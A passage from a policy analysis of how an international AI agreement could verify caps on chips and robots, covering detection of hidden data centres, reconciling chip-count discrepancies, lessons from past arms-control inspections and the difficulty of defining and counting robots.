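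Satellite images work best for the largest sites. Analysts can look for new buildings, transformers, generators and rows of chillers, and infrared images can show whether the cooling is running. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as an independent check because company publications are not enough. But images don't show which chips a building contains. Ordinary cloud data centres, cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similar cooling equipment and would cause false alarms. Epoch AI therefore combines images with building permits and other local legal documents, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes. These documents would be less helpful in a country whose government was helping to hide the site.

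Public searches miss most AI clusters. Epoch AI estimates that by early 2025 it had found 10 to 20% of them, measured by computing power. Its coverage was 43% for Meta but about 2% for the Nvidia chips designed for China. Most owners of the missing clusters had no treaty to evade and just hadn't published the details. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, but they would also face owners who were trying to hide their clusters.

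Electricity records could reveal smaller sites. A utility can see how much power a customer uses, and a supposed warehouse that draws 1.3 megawatts all day would be worth investigating. The same load would hardly stand out at a steelworks, though, and a site with its own generators might not appear in the utility's records at all. Foreign inspectors would also need the utility to cooperate. Newer chips generally do more work per watt, so the same amount of computing would be harder to notice from its power use.

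Koopmanschap and Barten assess how well a verifier could detect hidden sites without help, with access to the country's airspace, and with cooperation from its utilities. None of these approaches can reliably detect a site with 100 H100-equivalents. If the owner actively conceals the site, they think nobody could completely rule out one with 10,000 or even 100,000, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that underwater data centres and other well-hidden sites with strong security would be hard to detect with the available methods.

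### Purchases and people

A data centre also needs switches, cables, transformers and cooling equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using suppliers' public statements and private records to find undeclared sites. Purchases alone would produce many false alarms because legitimate data centres buy the same things. A mismatch between what a company buys and what it can use is more revealing. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the company receiving the servers didn't have the capacity to store or use as many as it was buying.

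Large orders can attract attention before delivery. One broker's $120 million order was big enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia, according to a press report quoted by Epoch AI. Epoch AI still lists the broker's 2,400 chips as allegedly smuggled, so one inspection around the time of purchase is not enough to rule out smuggling. Financial records would help even less with small clusters. At 2025 prices, 100 H100s cost about $3 million, which many companies could spend on ordinary equipment, and buyers could divide the purchase among several sellers.

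Whistleblowers can report a site of any size, but the chance of a report depends on how many people know about the site. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, a project with 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure that year, while one with 20 people has an 18% chance. This assumes that they decide independently. In a country where everyone fears the same punishment, the chance could be much lower. People may also make false reports because they misunderstand what they saw, hold a grudge or want a reward. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* still considers whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, and notes that they can cover both chip production and the use of AI models.

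National technical means (a state's own satellites and signals intelligence) and human agents could find orders and budgets as well as buildings. Neither has a fixed minimum size of operation it can detect, but success depends on access to the right people or messages. Intelligence agencies may also be reluctant to show inspectors their evidence because that could expose the source.

### Combining weak signals

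Bayes' rule shows how much several pieces of evidence are worth together:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each signal

The likelihood ratio for a signal is how often the signal occurs at hidden data centres divided by how often it occurs at other buildings. Multiplying the ratios for several signals is correct only if the signals are independent within each group.

In a worked example, inspectors have a list of 1,000 large buildings, 10 of which contain hidden data centres. High electricity use occurs at 60% of the hidden sites and 10% of the others, so it is 6 times as common at hidden sites. Unusual heat is 5 times as common (60% and 12%), and suspicious purchases are 4 times as common (40% and 10%). A building with all three signals would have odds of (10 ÷ 990) × 6 × 5 × 4, or about 1.2 to 1, of containing a hidden data centre. That is a 55% chance, compared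 with 1% before considering the signals.

But almost any building that uses a lot of electricity also gives off a lot of heat. Suppose that among buildings with high electricity use, 90% of hidden data centres and 75% of other buildings show unusual heat. The heat has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and the chance that a building hides chips falls from 55% to 23%. Inspectors who treated the signals as independent would expect to find hidden chips in more than half of the buildings they visited, but would find them in fewer than a quarter. A credible report from a former employee would help more than another infrared image. If the report had a ratio of 10 and were independent of the other evidence, it would raise the chance from 23% to 74%.

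Reports from human sources can also share a cause of error. In 2003 the US claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, largely on the word of one defector, codenamed Curveball, whose account was false. Analysts should trace each report to its origin before they count it as a separate signal.

Searches that find nothing need the same care. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a country has a large hidden site, and a search would find such a site 70% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 7%. A second, independent search that also finds nothing would reduce it to about 2%. But if the first search missed a site because it was underground, repeating the search with the same satellite would not help.

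### Plan A's missing 1.5%

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Public data alone would not justify that much optimism. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about 1 million of the 20.2 million chips in their count, or 5%, to remain unaccounted for after further tracing, and they use this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling equals about 3% of world compute. Neither figure directly contradicts Plan A, because governments could demand private records and many smuggled chips may be in commercial data centres whose owners would declare them. But 98.5% is a forecast of how well a search would go, so negotiators shouldn't treat it as a measurement.

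Plan A argues that the gap is tolerable because the missing chips could achieve little. In one branch of its scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. A commenter speaking for Plan A, replying under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading developers had before the deal. That estimate assumes a competent effort to divert chips in advance. The project would also struggle to get help from the best legally operated AI systems, because their operators would monitor their use.

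The reply gives about a 10% chance that a covert project would reach AI at the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then. These numbers can fairly be judged as forecasts, because the AI Futures Project presents the deal as a recommendation but its consequences as predictions. By these estimates, cheating with hidden chips appears to be a smaller danger to Plan A than political failure.

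The argument depends on both the amount of hidden compute and how efficiently the project uses it. If the hidden share were 4.5% instead of 1.5%, the project's disadvantage would shrink from 30-fold to 10-fold, other things being equal. A much better AI design, perhaps a brain-like one as another reader suggests, could have a similar effect. The reply to that reader is that such sudden improvements have been rare with much less compute than the leading developers use, though advances in neuroscience might make one easier. The 10% estimate therefore seems reasonable if progress continues to depend mainly on compute, but it would be much less reliable after a major discovery.

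### Tracking chips or searching for data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying mainly on chip tracking. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, whereas chips come through a narrow supply chain. Developers may also learn to train one model across many small sites, so a verifier who found only large buildings could miss the whole project.

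The largest successful training run across scattered sites so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, as Alexander notes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. That is reassuring for Plan A but less so for MIRI's halt. If a frontier model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 0.1% is 5 × 10²³, well within the range where the MIRI draft requires approval.

The main argument for unilateral intelligence is that it doesn't need the other side's permission. Intelligence agencies can start before a treaty exists, compare the first declarations made under it with their own estimates, and continue if inspectors have to leave. The Institute for Progress recommended in 2026 that US intelligence agencies "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring". It also wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification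 measures, so it does not see spying as a substitute for an agreement.

Chip tracking gives a better count than satellite images because inspectors can check serial numbers, while even very good images give only a rough idea of how many chips a building holds. Intelligence is most useful for the chips that tracking misses, such as those sold before the treaty or made in a secret factory. States should therefore focus their searches on these chips instead of trying to recount the chips in every data centre.

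### Settling a discrepancy

When the declared and observed figures disagree, inspectors first have to decide whether the gap is large enough to matter. They can do this by comparing it with the standard error, the typical size of mistakes in the count. In the earlier example, 30,000 chips were missing from an expected 6.8 million. If the standard error were 12,000, random mistakes would produce a shortfall at least that large about 0.6% of the time. A body that checked 200 such balances would get about one false alarm a year, so it should begin with a routine query rather than an accusation. For registered chips, a single missing serial number is enough to justify a query.

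The query should list the missing chips, give their last known location and set a deadline for the owner to explain. In a case like Megaspeed's, the 50,000 chips might be in transit, at a site nobody visited, or with another buyer. Epoch AI considers it possible that none reached China. Inspectors would ask for shipping documents and resale contracts, then check them with the carrier and the buyer, who may have no reason to protect the owner.

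A clerical error changes the records without moving any chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its total for other owners, which had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. Correcting the mistake brought the ownership figures into line with a separate count of sales. An owner's honest correction should likewise explain the whole gap and agree with records that the owner cannot edit.

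Loss means the chips are gone, but not to a secret project. If chips broke, the site should have repair tickets, warranty claims and usually the chips themselves. If they were stolen, there should be a police report and an insurance claim from soon afterwards. Failure rates should also be normal for each model's age and workload. If a site reports that its newest chips are failing five times as often as the same model elsewhere, inspectors should ask to see the broken chips.

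Concealment is more likely if the owner's explanation keeps changing, the documents come only from related companies, or several errors all reduce the declared total. Fake servers with real serial numbers, such as those in the Super Micro indictment, are much stronger evidence because an accounting mistake cannot produce them. But concealment by a company doesn't prove that its government knew. Inspectors should look for official orders, state funding or obstruction before they blame the state.

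If the explanation fails, the other party should be able to demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a place it chooses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining such inspections with satellite images and publicly available information. Inspectors can also compare a data centre with its plans to check for hidden rooms. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, yet no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. An agreement between two rivals would work better with a fixed annual number of inspections that neither side may refuse. New START, a nuclear treaty between the US and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, which made them routine. A quota would also let a government act on secret intelligence without revealing its source,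 while limiting searches made only to harass the other side or learn its secrets.

The deadlines for resolving a discrepancy should depend on how quickly someone could do harm with the missing chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state up to ten days to answer a request for clarification. That would be too slow under MIRI's proposed halt, because a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the banned amount of training compute in 12 days. A query about that many chips would need an answer within a day or two. Plan A estimates that a covert project would take years, so inspectors could spend several weeks checking an explanation before demanding a visit.

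A technical body should then publish a finding that gives the number of chips still missing, the most likely explanation and how confident it is. Each government would decide for itself whether this amounted to a breach, since either rival could otherwise block a formal verdict against itself. An honest error would only require correcting the register. Until a country explains a larger gap, the missing chips should count as working chips under its cap. A country missing 30,000 H100s would have to switch off the same amount of compute elsewhere or delay new installations. This would limit the benefit of hiding chips even when inspectors couldn't prove who took them. If concealment were proven, the other party could also demand more inspections, stop chip deliveries or, in a serious case, suspend its own limits.

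## Deciding what inspectors may see in factories with civil and military uses

An inspector who counts AI chips at a packaging plant can also learn who the plant's customers are, how many of its chips fail and how fast it works. Competitors would like to have this information, and some of the plant's output may go to the armed forces. The same problem arises wherever inspectors monitor dual-use production, which serves both permitted, usually civil, purposes and restricted ones. Permitted and restricted items may look alike, so inspectors have to get close enough to tell them apart, and they then also see things the agreement doesn't cover.

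### The transparency and security trade-off

Rival states could often save money by agreeing to arm less, but such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a conflict between two requirements. Inspectors must be likely enough to detect cheating to deter it, but they must not learn so much that their own government would rather use the information to attack, or to win an arms race, than keep the agreement.

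Coe and Vaynman's model expresses the first requirement as an inequality. Without its discount for future payoffs, it is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't succeeded yet. *S* is the benefit of the deal that a cheater would lose if exposed, *G* is the gain from arming successfully, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side includes λ because the model assumes that everyone learns of new arms once they exist.

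In a worked example, *S* is 100, λ is 10% and *k* is 5. A 28% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if success is worth 400, but the chance has to be 94% if success is worth 1,000. A halt to AI development also raises the value of a hidden cluster.

The second requirement limits how high τ can go, since better detection usually takes more access. If the most access a state can safely allow gives inspectors a 50% chance of detecting cheating, a deal is possible in the first example but not in the second. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

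"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" takes its evidence from three rivalries that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. In one of them, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it could have exposed his security arrangements. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the US was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he still had weapons. A verifier of a chip agreement could make the same mistake, so a refused inspection should count as weaker evidence of cheating than a fake server or a forged record.

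Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. The naval powers could still limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. These cases show that governments feared inspections, but not that they would have agreed on limits without this fear. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), domestic uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can also make arms control possible.

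### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two properties of a technology affect how severe the trade-off is. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a permitted use or product from a restricted one. It depends on what the two look like, whether they share a development process, where their owners deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in the civil economy and the armed forces. It tends to increase as the technology becomes cheaper and people find more uses for it.

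Inspectors need to see more when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. What they see reveals more about unrelated weapons and businesses when the technology is highly integrated into the military and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some changed category over time.

| Technology | Episodes | Examples | Usual result |
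|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses, at least in the armed forces | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft | Agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
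| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 | No agreement with verification |

They call the last combination a "dead zone". They rated 23 episodes as strongly supporting their theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. The result is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the researchers were rating evidence for their own theory and only five episodes fall in the dead zone.

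More persuasive evidence comes from technologies whose civil and military uses became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The US stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Satellite technology became harder to classify, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

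Coe and Vaynman instead attribute the missile agreement to better spy satellites. If they are right, better sensors could make a chip agreement possible. If the change in the missiles mattered more, governments should try to make restricted hardware look different or keep it in separate places. Both explanations could be true, and a chip agreement could use both methods.

### Where AI chips fall on the two scales

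Vaynman and Volpe leave microprocessors and means of production out of their data because neither is a weapon in itself. They expect that most of the technologies they excluded have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and are highly integrated into both the military and the civilian economy. They predict that attempts to control AI will fail.

AI chips are hard to distinguish by use. An H100 used to answer customers' questions looks the same as one used to analyse pictures of military targets, and both come from the same factory. They may sit in the same data centre, and the owner can switch a chip from one use to the other by loading a different model. Integration is also high, because businesses in many industries, armies and intelligence agencies all use AI chips. A treaty that banned only military uses would therefore be in the dead zone.

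A cap on compute avoids much of this difficulty by counting every AI chip, whatever it does. Inspectors then only have to tell AI chips from other processors, which is fairly easy because their circuits and memory connections differ. This makes a cap more like the naval treaties, which covered technology that had many uses but whose restricted form was obvious. In *Proving the Negative*, an August article in the security magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) similarly places AI computing between missile silos and biotechnology. The naval comparison is still too favourable, because spies can't count chips inside a building as they could count battleships.

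Compliance with a limit on training depends on how compute is used, so inspectors at the monitored facilities that Scher and colleagues propose would have to distinguish forbidden training runs from permitted work.

The risk of exposing secrets also depends on where the inspectors are. Inspectors at a packaging plant might learn production rates and customers' orders, while those in a data centre could learn which sites support intelligence work and how a leading AI company trains its models. This is another reason to do as much of the counting as possible at the factory. Robots need a separate assessment because some of their military features are visible.

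### Votkinsk: two missiles with similar first stages

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites couldn't reliably track missiles on mobile launchers, so the US proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, but later realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In 1986 it began to consider more limited inspections, and then proposed close monitoring of a single production site, as Coe and Vaynman describe.

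The Soviet site, at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20, a banned missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometres and three warheads. It later assembled the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with one warhead. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* calls the two missiles' first stages identical. The treaty described the permitted missile's stage as "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" the banned missile's. It allowed a permitted missile to have one such stage, provided its maker produced no other stage resembling one from the banned missile. An inspector could identify an SS-25 from its second stage, but not from its first stage alone.

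Up to 30 American inspectors at a time lived at Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union could keep the same number at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah. The Americans checked departing vehicles and could have up to eight missile canisters opened each year. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. At missile bases, inspectors could also measure neutrons through a closed canister, since three warheads produce a different pattern from one.

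Each side could also make short-notice visits to other declared sites, 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, for a total of 185. Inspections ended in 2001, which Vaynman and Volpe interpret as a way to limit how much each side exposed. In 2019 the US left the treaty over a Russian cruise missile that a different company had developed, so inspectors at the Votkinsk gate would not have seen it even if they had stayed.

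A chip package also has features that an instrument could check without revealing everything. An H100's die is nearly 30 millimetres across, so an X-ray with a resolution of a tenth of a millimetre would show the size of the die and the number of memory stacks beside it, but would be far too coarse to show the circuits.

### Chemical plants: identifying the molecule

Almost every industrial country makes chemicals that could help someone build a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts these chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and their civil uses. A fourth group covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals.

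| Group | Example | Civil use | When routine inspections apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none | At every declared facility; a country may hold at most 1 tonne in total |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Above 10 tonnes a year for most ingredients of weapons |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | Above 200 tonnes a year |
| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | Very wide | Above 200 tonnes a year |

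Inspectors can test a sample for chemicals listed in the chemical weapons treaty, however ordinary the plant looks. They can set their instrument to report only those chemicals, which keeps the rest of the recipe secret. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect such secrets. Governments had less to fear, because chemical weapons belonged to specialised military units and a visit to a dye factory revealed little about the rest of the armed forces.

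Inspectors check the "other" plants much less closely. The treaty's inspectorate made 241 industry inspections in 2019, of which 169 were at these plants. More than 4,000 such plants are open to inspection, so at that rate the average plant would be inspected about once every 25 years. Inspectors must give five days' notice and can normally stay for only 24 hours.

To limit the burden on each country, the treaty also caps annual inspections at Schedule 3 and "other" sites at three plus 5% of the country's declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 sites can receive up to 8 inspections a year, and one with 340 or more can receive up to 20. If a country has 400 sites and the inspectorate chooses them at random, each site has at most a 5% chance of a visit in a given year and a 23% chance over five years. These low chances matter because some of the plants can switch products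 quickly, and a new weapon might use unlisted ingredients.

Phone-chip factories could fall into an "other" category under a compute agreement, because they make nothing on the restricted list but some could switch to AI chips. Light inspection would be acceptable where memory deliveries provided a separate check, but a factory that could make AI chips without imported memory would need more visits.

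### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has more than 180 members, but no inspectorate and no routine inspections. It prohibits biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same bacteria can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme. The equipment is just as hard to tell apart, since, as Daley notes, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents.

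Counting living material would hardly help, because it multiplies. With enough food and space, bacteria that double every 30 minutes would increase about a millionfold in ten hours. A missing vial could therefore matter as much as a missing tonne, and a material balance would have to detect losses too small to measure.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

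Government experts studied 21 possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993, and negotiators then worked on a protocol until the US rejected the draft in 2001. The technology itself was only part of the problem. Daley also mentions disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence research and export controls. Vaynman and Volpe count the case as moderate support for their theory because states reached an agreement but could not verify it.

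Counting works much better for chips than for bacteria, because a hidden H100 does not multiply. Model weights are more like bacteria, since anyone with a copy can make more.

### Choosing methods for chip factories and data centres

Under managed access, the inspected state may hide sensitive things but must find another way to answer the inspectors' question. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists techniques for doing this in challenge inspections. The host can remove papers, log off computers and limit tests to relevant chemicals, while inspectors can pick a share of the buildings at random and enter those. A packaging plant could similarly hide its customers' names on the production schedule and let inspectors choose which batches to count.

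Shrouding means covering equipment that inspectors don't need to see. At a missile plant, inspectors can ignore any covered object too small to contain a missile. That rule would fail at a chip plant because packaged chips are so small. The owner could cover screens and the controls of fixed machines, but inspectors would have to X-ray or weigh anything movable before it left under a cover.

Inspection quotas suit data centres, which are too numerous for permanent teams. Suppose a country has 200 declared data centres and its rival may visit 20 a year, chosen at random. If the country cheats at one site, inspectors have a 10% chance of visiting it that year. If it cheats at 10 sites, they have a 66% chance of visiting at least one. The quota therefore deters widespread cheating reasonably well but does little to deter cheating at a single site. Reserving some visits for sites that other evidence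 makes suspicious would help.

Resident inspectors make more sense at packaging plants, which are few and run continuously. If 20 plants each had a team of 30, as Votkinsk did, the agreement would need 600 inspectors at a time. Their long stay would also let them learn a plant's routines, so they should work only at the gate, the final test bench and the store for failed packages.

Jointly trusted instruments could reduce what those inspectors need to see. A counter at the test bench might report only the number of packages of each registered model. The owner has to trust that it records nothing else, and the inspectors have to trust that nobody has rigged it. One solution is to build several copies from an open design and let each side pick some at random to dismantle. If a state rigged 3 out of 10 copies and its rival dismantled 5, the rival would have a 92% chance of picking at least one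 rigged copy, although its engineers would still have to recognise the tampering.

Harack proposes a larger version of the same idea, in which a data centre verified by both sides can run calculations on secret records without disclosing them. It is mainly meant to check how chips are used, so a chip count could start with the simpler counter. Harack also advises keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Coe and Vaynman suggest relying on a third party that reveals only whether a state has complied, but each side might suspect the third party of helping the other. That suspicion would be strong between the US and China, so both should be able to examine the instruments for themselves.

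The most promising way to verify a cap is to use resident inspectors and joint counters at packaging plants, and quotas and managed access at data centres and other chip factories. This would put the most intrusive monitoring where it gives the best count and exposes the fewest military secrets.

### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. A state that fears spying restricts the data it gives inspectors, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. In the other country, opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

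Better AI can speed up this cycle, because software that finds violations can also extract secrets from records that look harmless. For example, records of when chips were available or out of order, combined with power use, job advertisements and satellite images, might reveal when a company plans to finish its next model. Future systems might extract even more from the same data, so a state has to consider what its rival could learn from it years later.

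How much doubt a government will accept is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the US wanted seven. In a hypothetical year with 20 suspicious tremors, three inspections would have covered 15% of them and seven would have covered 35%, so either number would have left some doubt. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

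Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Daley admits that nobody has shown this would work for advanced AI computing against a hostile state. He also wants both sides to test possible ways of cheating before their negotiating positions become fixed. Scientists did similar work for the nuclear test ban over two decades, but AI negotiators would need much shorter testing cycles.

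The feedback loop is plausible, but Daley doesn't measure its strength, and a better instrument can improve detection while protecting secrets, as the INF sensor did. His example also requires more disclosure than a chip count, because states must declare large training runs in advance and let monitors examine records of chip use. A count could still reveal how much compute a country could mobilise and where, so inspectors should keep site lists confidential even if they publish national totals.

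In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues also draw on lessons from past cooperation. They recommend turning broad goals into claims that someone can check, such as a promise to own no more than 10 million H100-equivalents rather than a promise to develop AI responsibly. They describe verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary approaches, and call for research on mechanisms that both countries trust. They caution that some of the mechanisms are less mature than others and need testing with industry and public authorities.

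### The objection that counting and capping misreads AI

Some critics think arms control is the wrong approach to AI altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a kind of weapon that states can count and cap, because they see it as a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief, prepare a phishing campaign and help design proteins, and inspectors would find no change in the inventory. They disclose in a note that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.

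The objection works against a treaty that tries to count AI capabilities or ban particular uses, but a compute cap limits an input. Harack points out that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is a physical asset. Dodge and Hochberg say that hours of chip time are not suited to ceilings, but a limit on the number of chips also limits the hours. A country with a million chips can use at most 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, whether it uses them for legal briefs or phishing.

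Dodge and Hochberg favour strict controls on chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access, imposed by the US and its allies without China's consent. These controls also require someone to find out where chips go, and they acknowledge that current enforcement lets some through. Their deeper objection to a treaty is that they expect China to cheat while American courts make American companies comply. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which other governments knew about but did not stop.

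The German example supports their point about enforcement more than their claim that verification is nearly impossible. Inspectors can't make a government respond to the evidence of cheating they provide. But Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials thought the intrusive inspections in Germany had worked while they lasted.

The reply about inputs leaves one part of the objection unanswered. A cap applies to helpful and harmful uses alike, so it restricts medical research along with weapons design. Vaynman and Volpe observe that states have had little reason to limit most general-purpose technologies because the benefits of mutual restraint were low. Plan A and MIRI's draft both assume that AI is different because the total amount of compute is itself dangerous. A government that rejects this assumption would have little reason to accept the cap, even if inspectors could count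 every chip without learning any secrets.

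## Choosing a measure of robot capacity

A robot cap is meant to limit capacity, the physical work that a country's robots could do in a given time. Inspectors can look up a chip's peak speed, but no comparable figure exists for robots. A welding arm, a drone and a robot vacuum cleaner all move under computer control, but there is no accepted way to compare their capacity. The cap's drafters have to decide which machines to include and what to measure about each one.

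### What counts as a robot

ISO 8373:2021, the robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization, defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" that is programmable in three or more axes. A manipulator is an arm-like chain of segments that turn or slide relative to one another, and an axis is one direction of movement. The robot may be fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform, and is used for automation in an industrial environment. Müller (2025) points out in *World Robotics 2025* that the standard doesn't clearly define an industrial environment, so an arm in a laboratory may or may not qualify.

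The definition leaves out most other machines that could do physical work. Drones, self-driving lorries and most of the wheeled robots that carry goods around warehouses have no arm. A computer-controlled milling machine has several programmable axes, but it is built for one kind of process. Humanoids have arms, but many work outside industry. ISO's general definition of a robot is much wider and covers any programmed mechanism that moves, handles or positions things with some autonomy. However, it excludes machines that a person operates remotely, even though a software update could later let them work by themselves.

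The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association whose statistical department Müller directs, has added its own rules. It excludes loading equipment controlled by the machine tool it serves, but counts an arm with its own controller. A builder could therefore remove a loading arm from the count by moving its control into the machine tool. If an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot. An industrial-type arm that serves drinks in a bar appears in both sets of statistics.

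IFR's *Humanoid Robot Survey* uses separate criteria for humanoids: a human-like torso, arms, human-like perception and either legs or wheels. A wheeled platform with two arms could thus count as three robots under the older rules, or as one humanoid if it had a torso and the right sensors. The difference hardly matters for market research, but under a cap it would determine how many permits the owner needed.

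### How many robots there are

Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and had 5 million in operation by the end of the year, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%, and the US was second with almost 38,500. Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025) reported that China had 2,027,000 robots in operation at the end of 2024. Adding the 2025 installations, without subtracting retired robots, gives at most 2.38 million at the end of 2025, a little under half of the world total.

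Depending on how "robot" is defined, a cap could cover about 600,000 new machines a year or about 50 million. Epoch AI estimates that companies made 33 million wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners), 16 million drones and 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025. Plan A's American cap of 80 million robots in 2032 is 16 times the number of industrial robots now working worldwide, but less than three years' output of wheeled robots at the 2025 rate.

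Estimates of humanoid sales in 2025 range from 7,000 to 18,000. The research firm Omdia expected about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), and IDC expected about 18,000, according to Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*. The lowest estimate comes from IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, which includes only humanoids taller than 140 centimetres. IFR also leaves out consumer and military humanoids, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, though a treaty could hardly exclude the military ones.

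The shipment figures for the first half of 2026 are higher but no closer together. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives IDC's total as nearly 25,000. The firms also disagree about Agibot, the largest maker. Smart Analytics Global counts 8,400 humanoids shipped (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026), while Counterpoint counts about 9,700 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*).

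China's share is also uncertain. Koetsier puts it at 95%, citing IDC data, while TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) also attributes its figure to IDC. One figure may count robots that Chinese companies made, and the other robots that customers in China received. A treaty would have to specify which country's cap an exported robot counts toward, and when it moves from one country's cap to the other's.

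### Why industry statistics are not verification

IFR collects its industrial figures directly from most large suppliers and uses data from national trade associations to check them and fill gaps. It requires its members to report but only invites other suppliers to do so. China's association can legally share figures only for its own members. Müller nevertheless considers the coverage almost complete, and comparing supplier data with association data is a reasonable check for market research.

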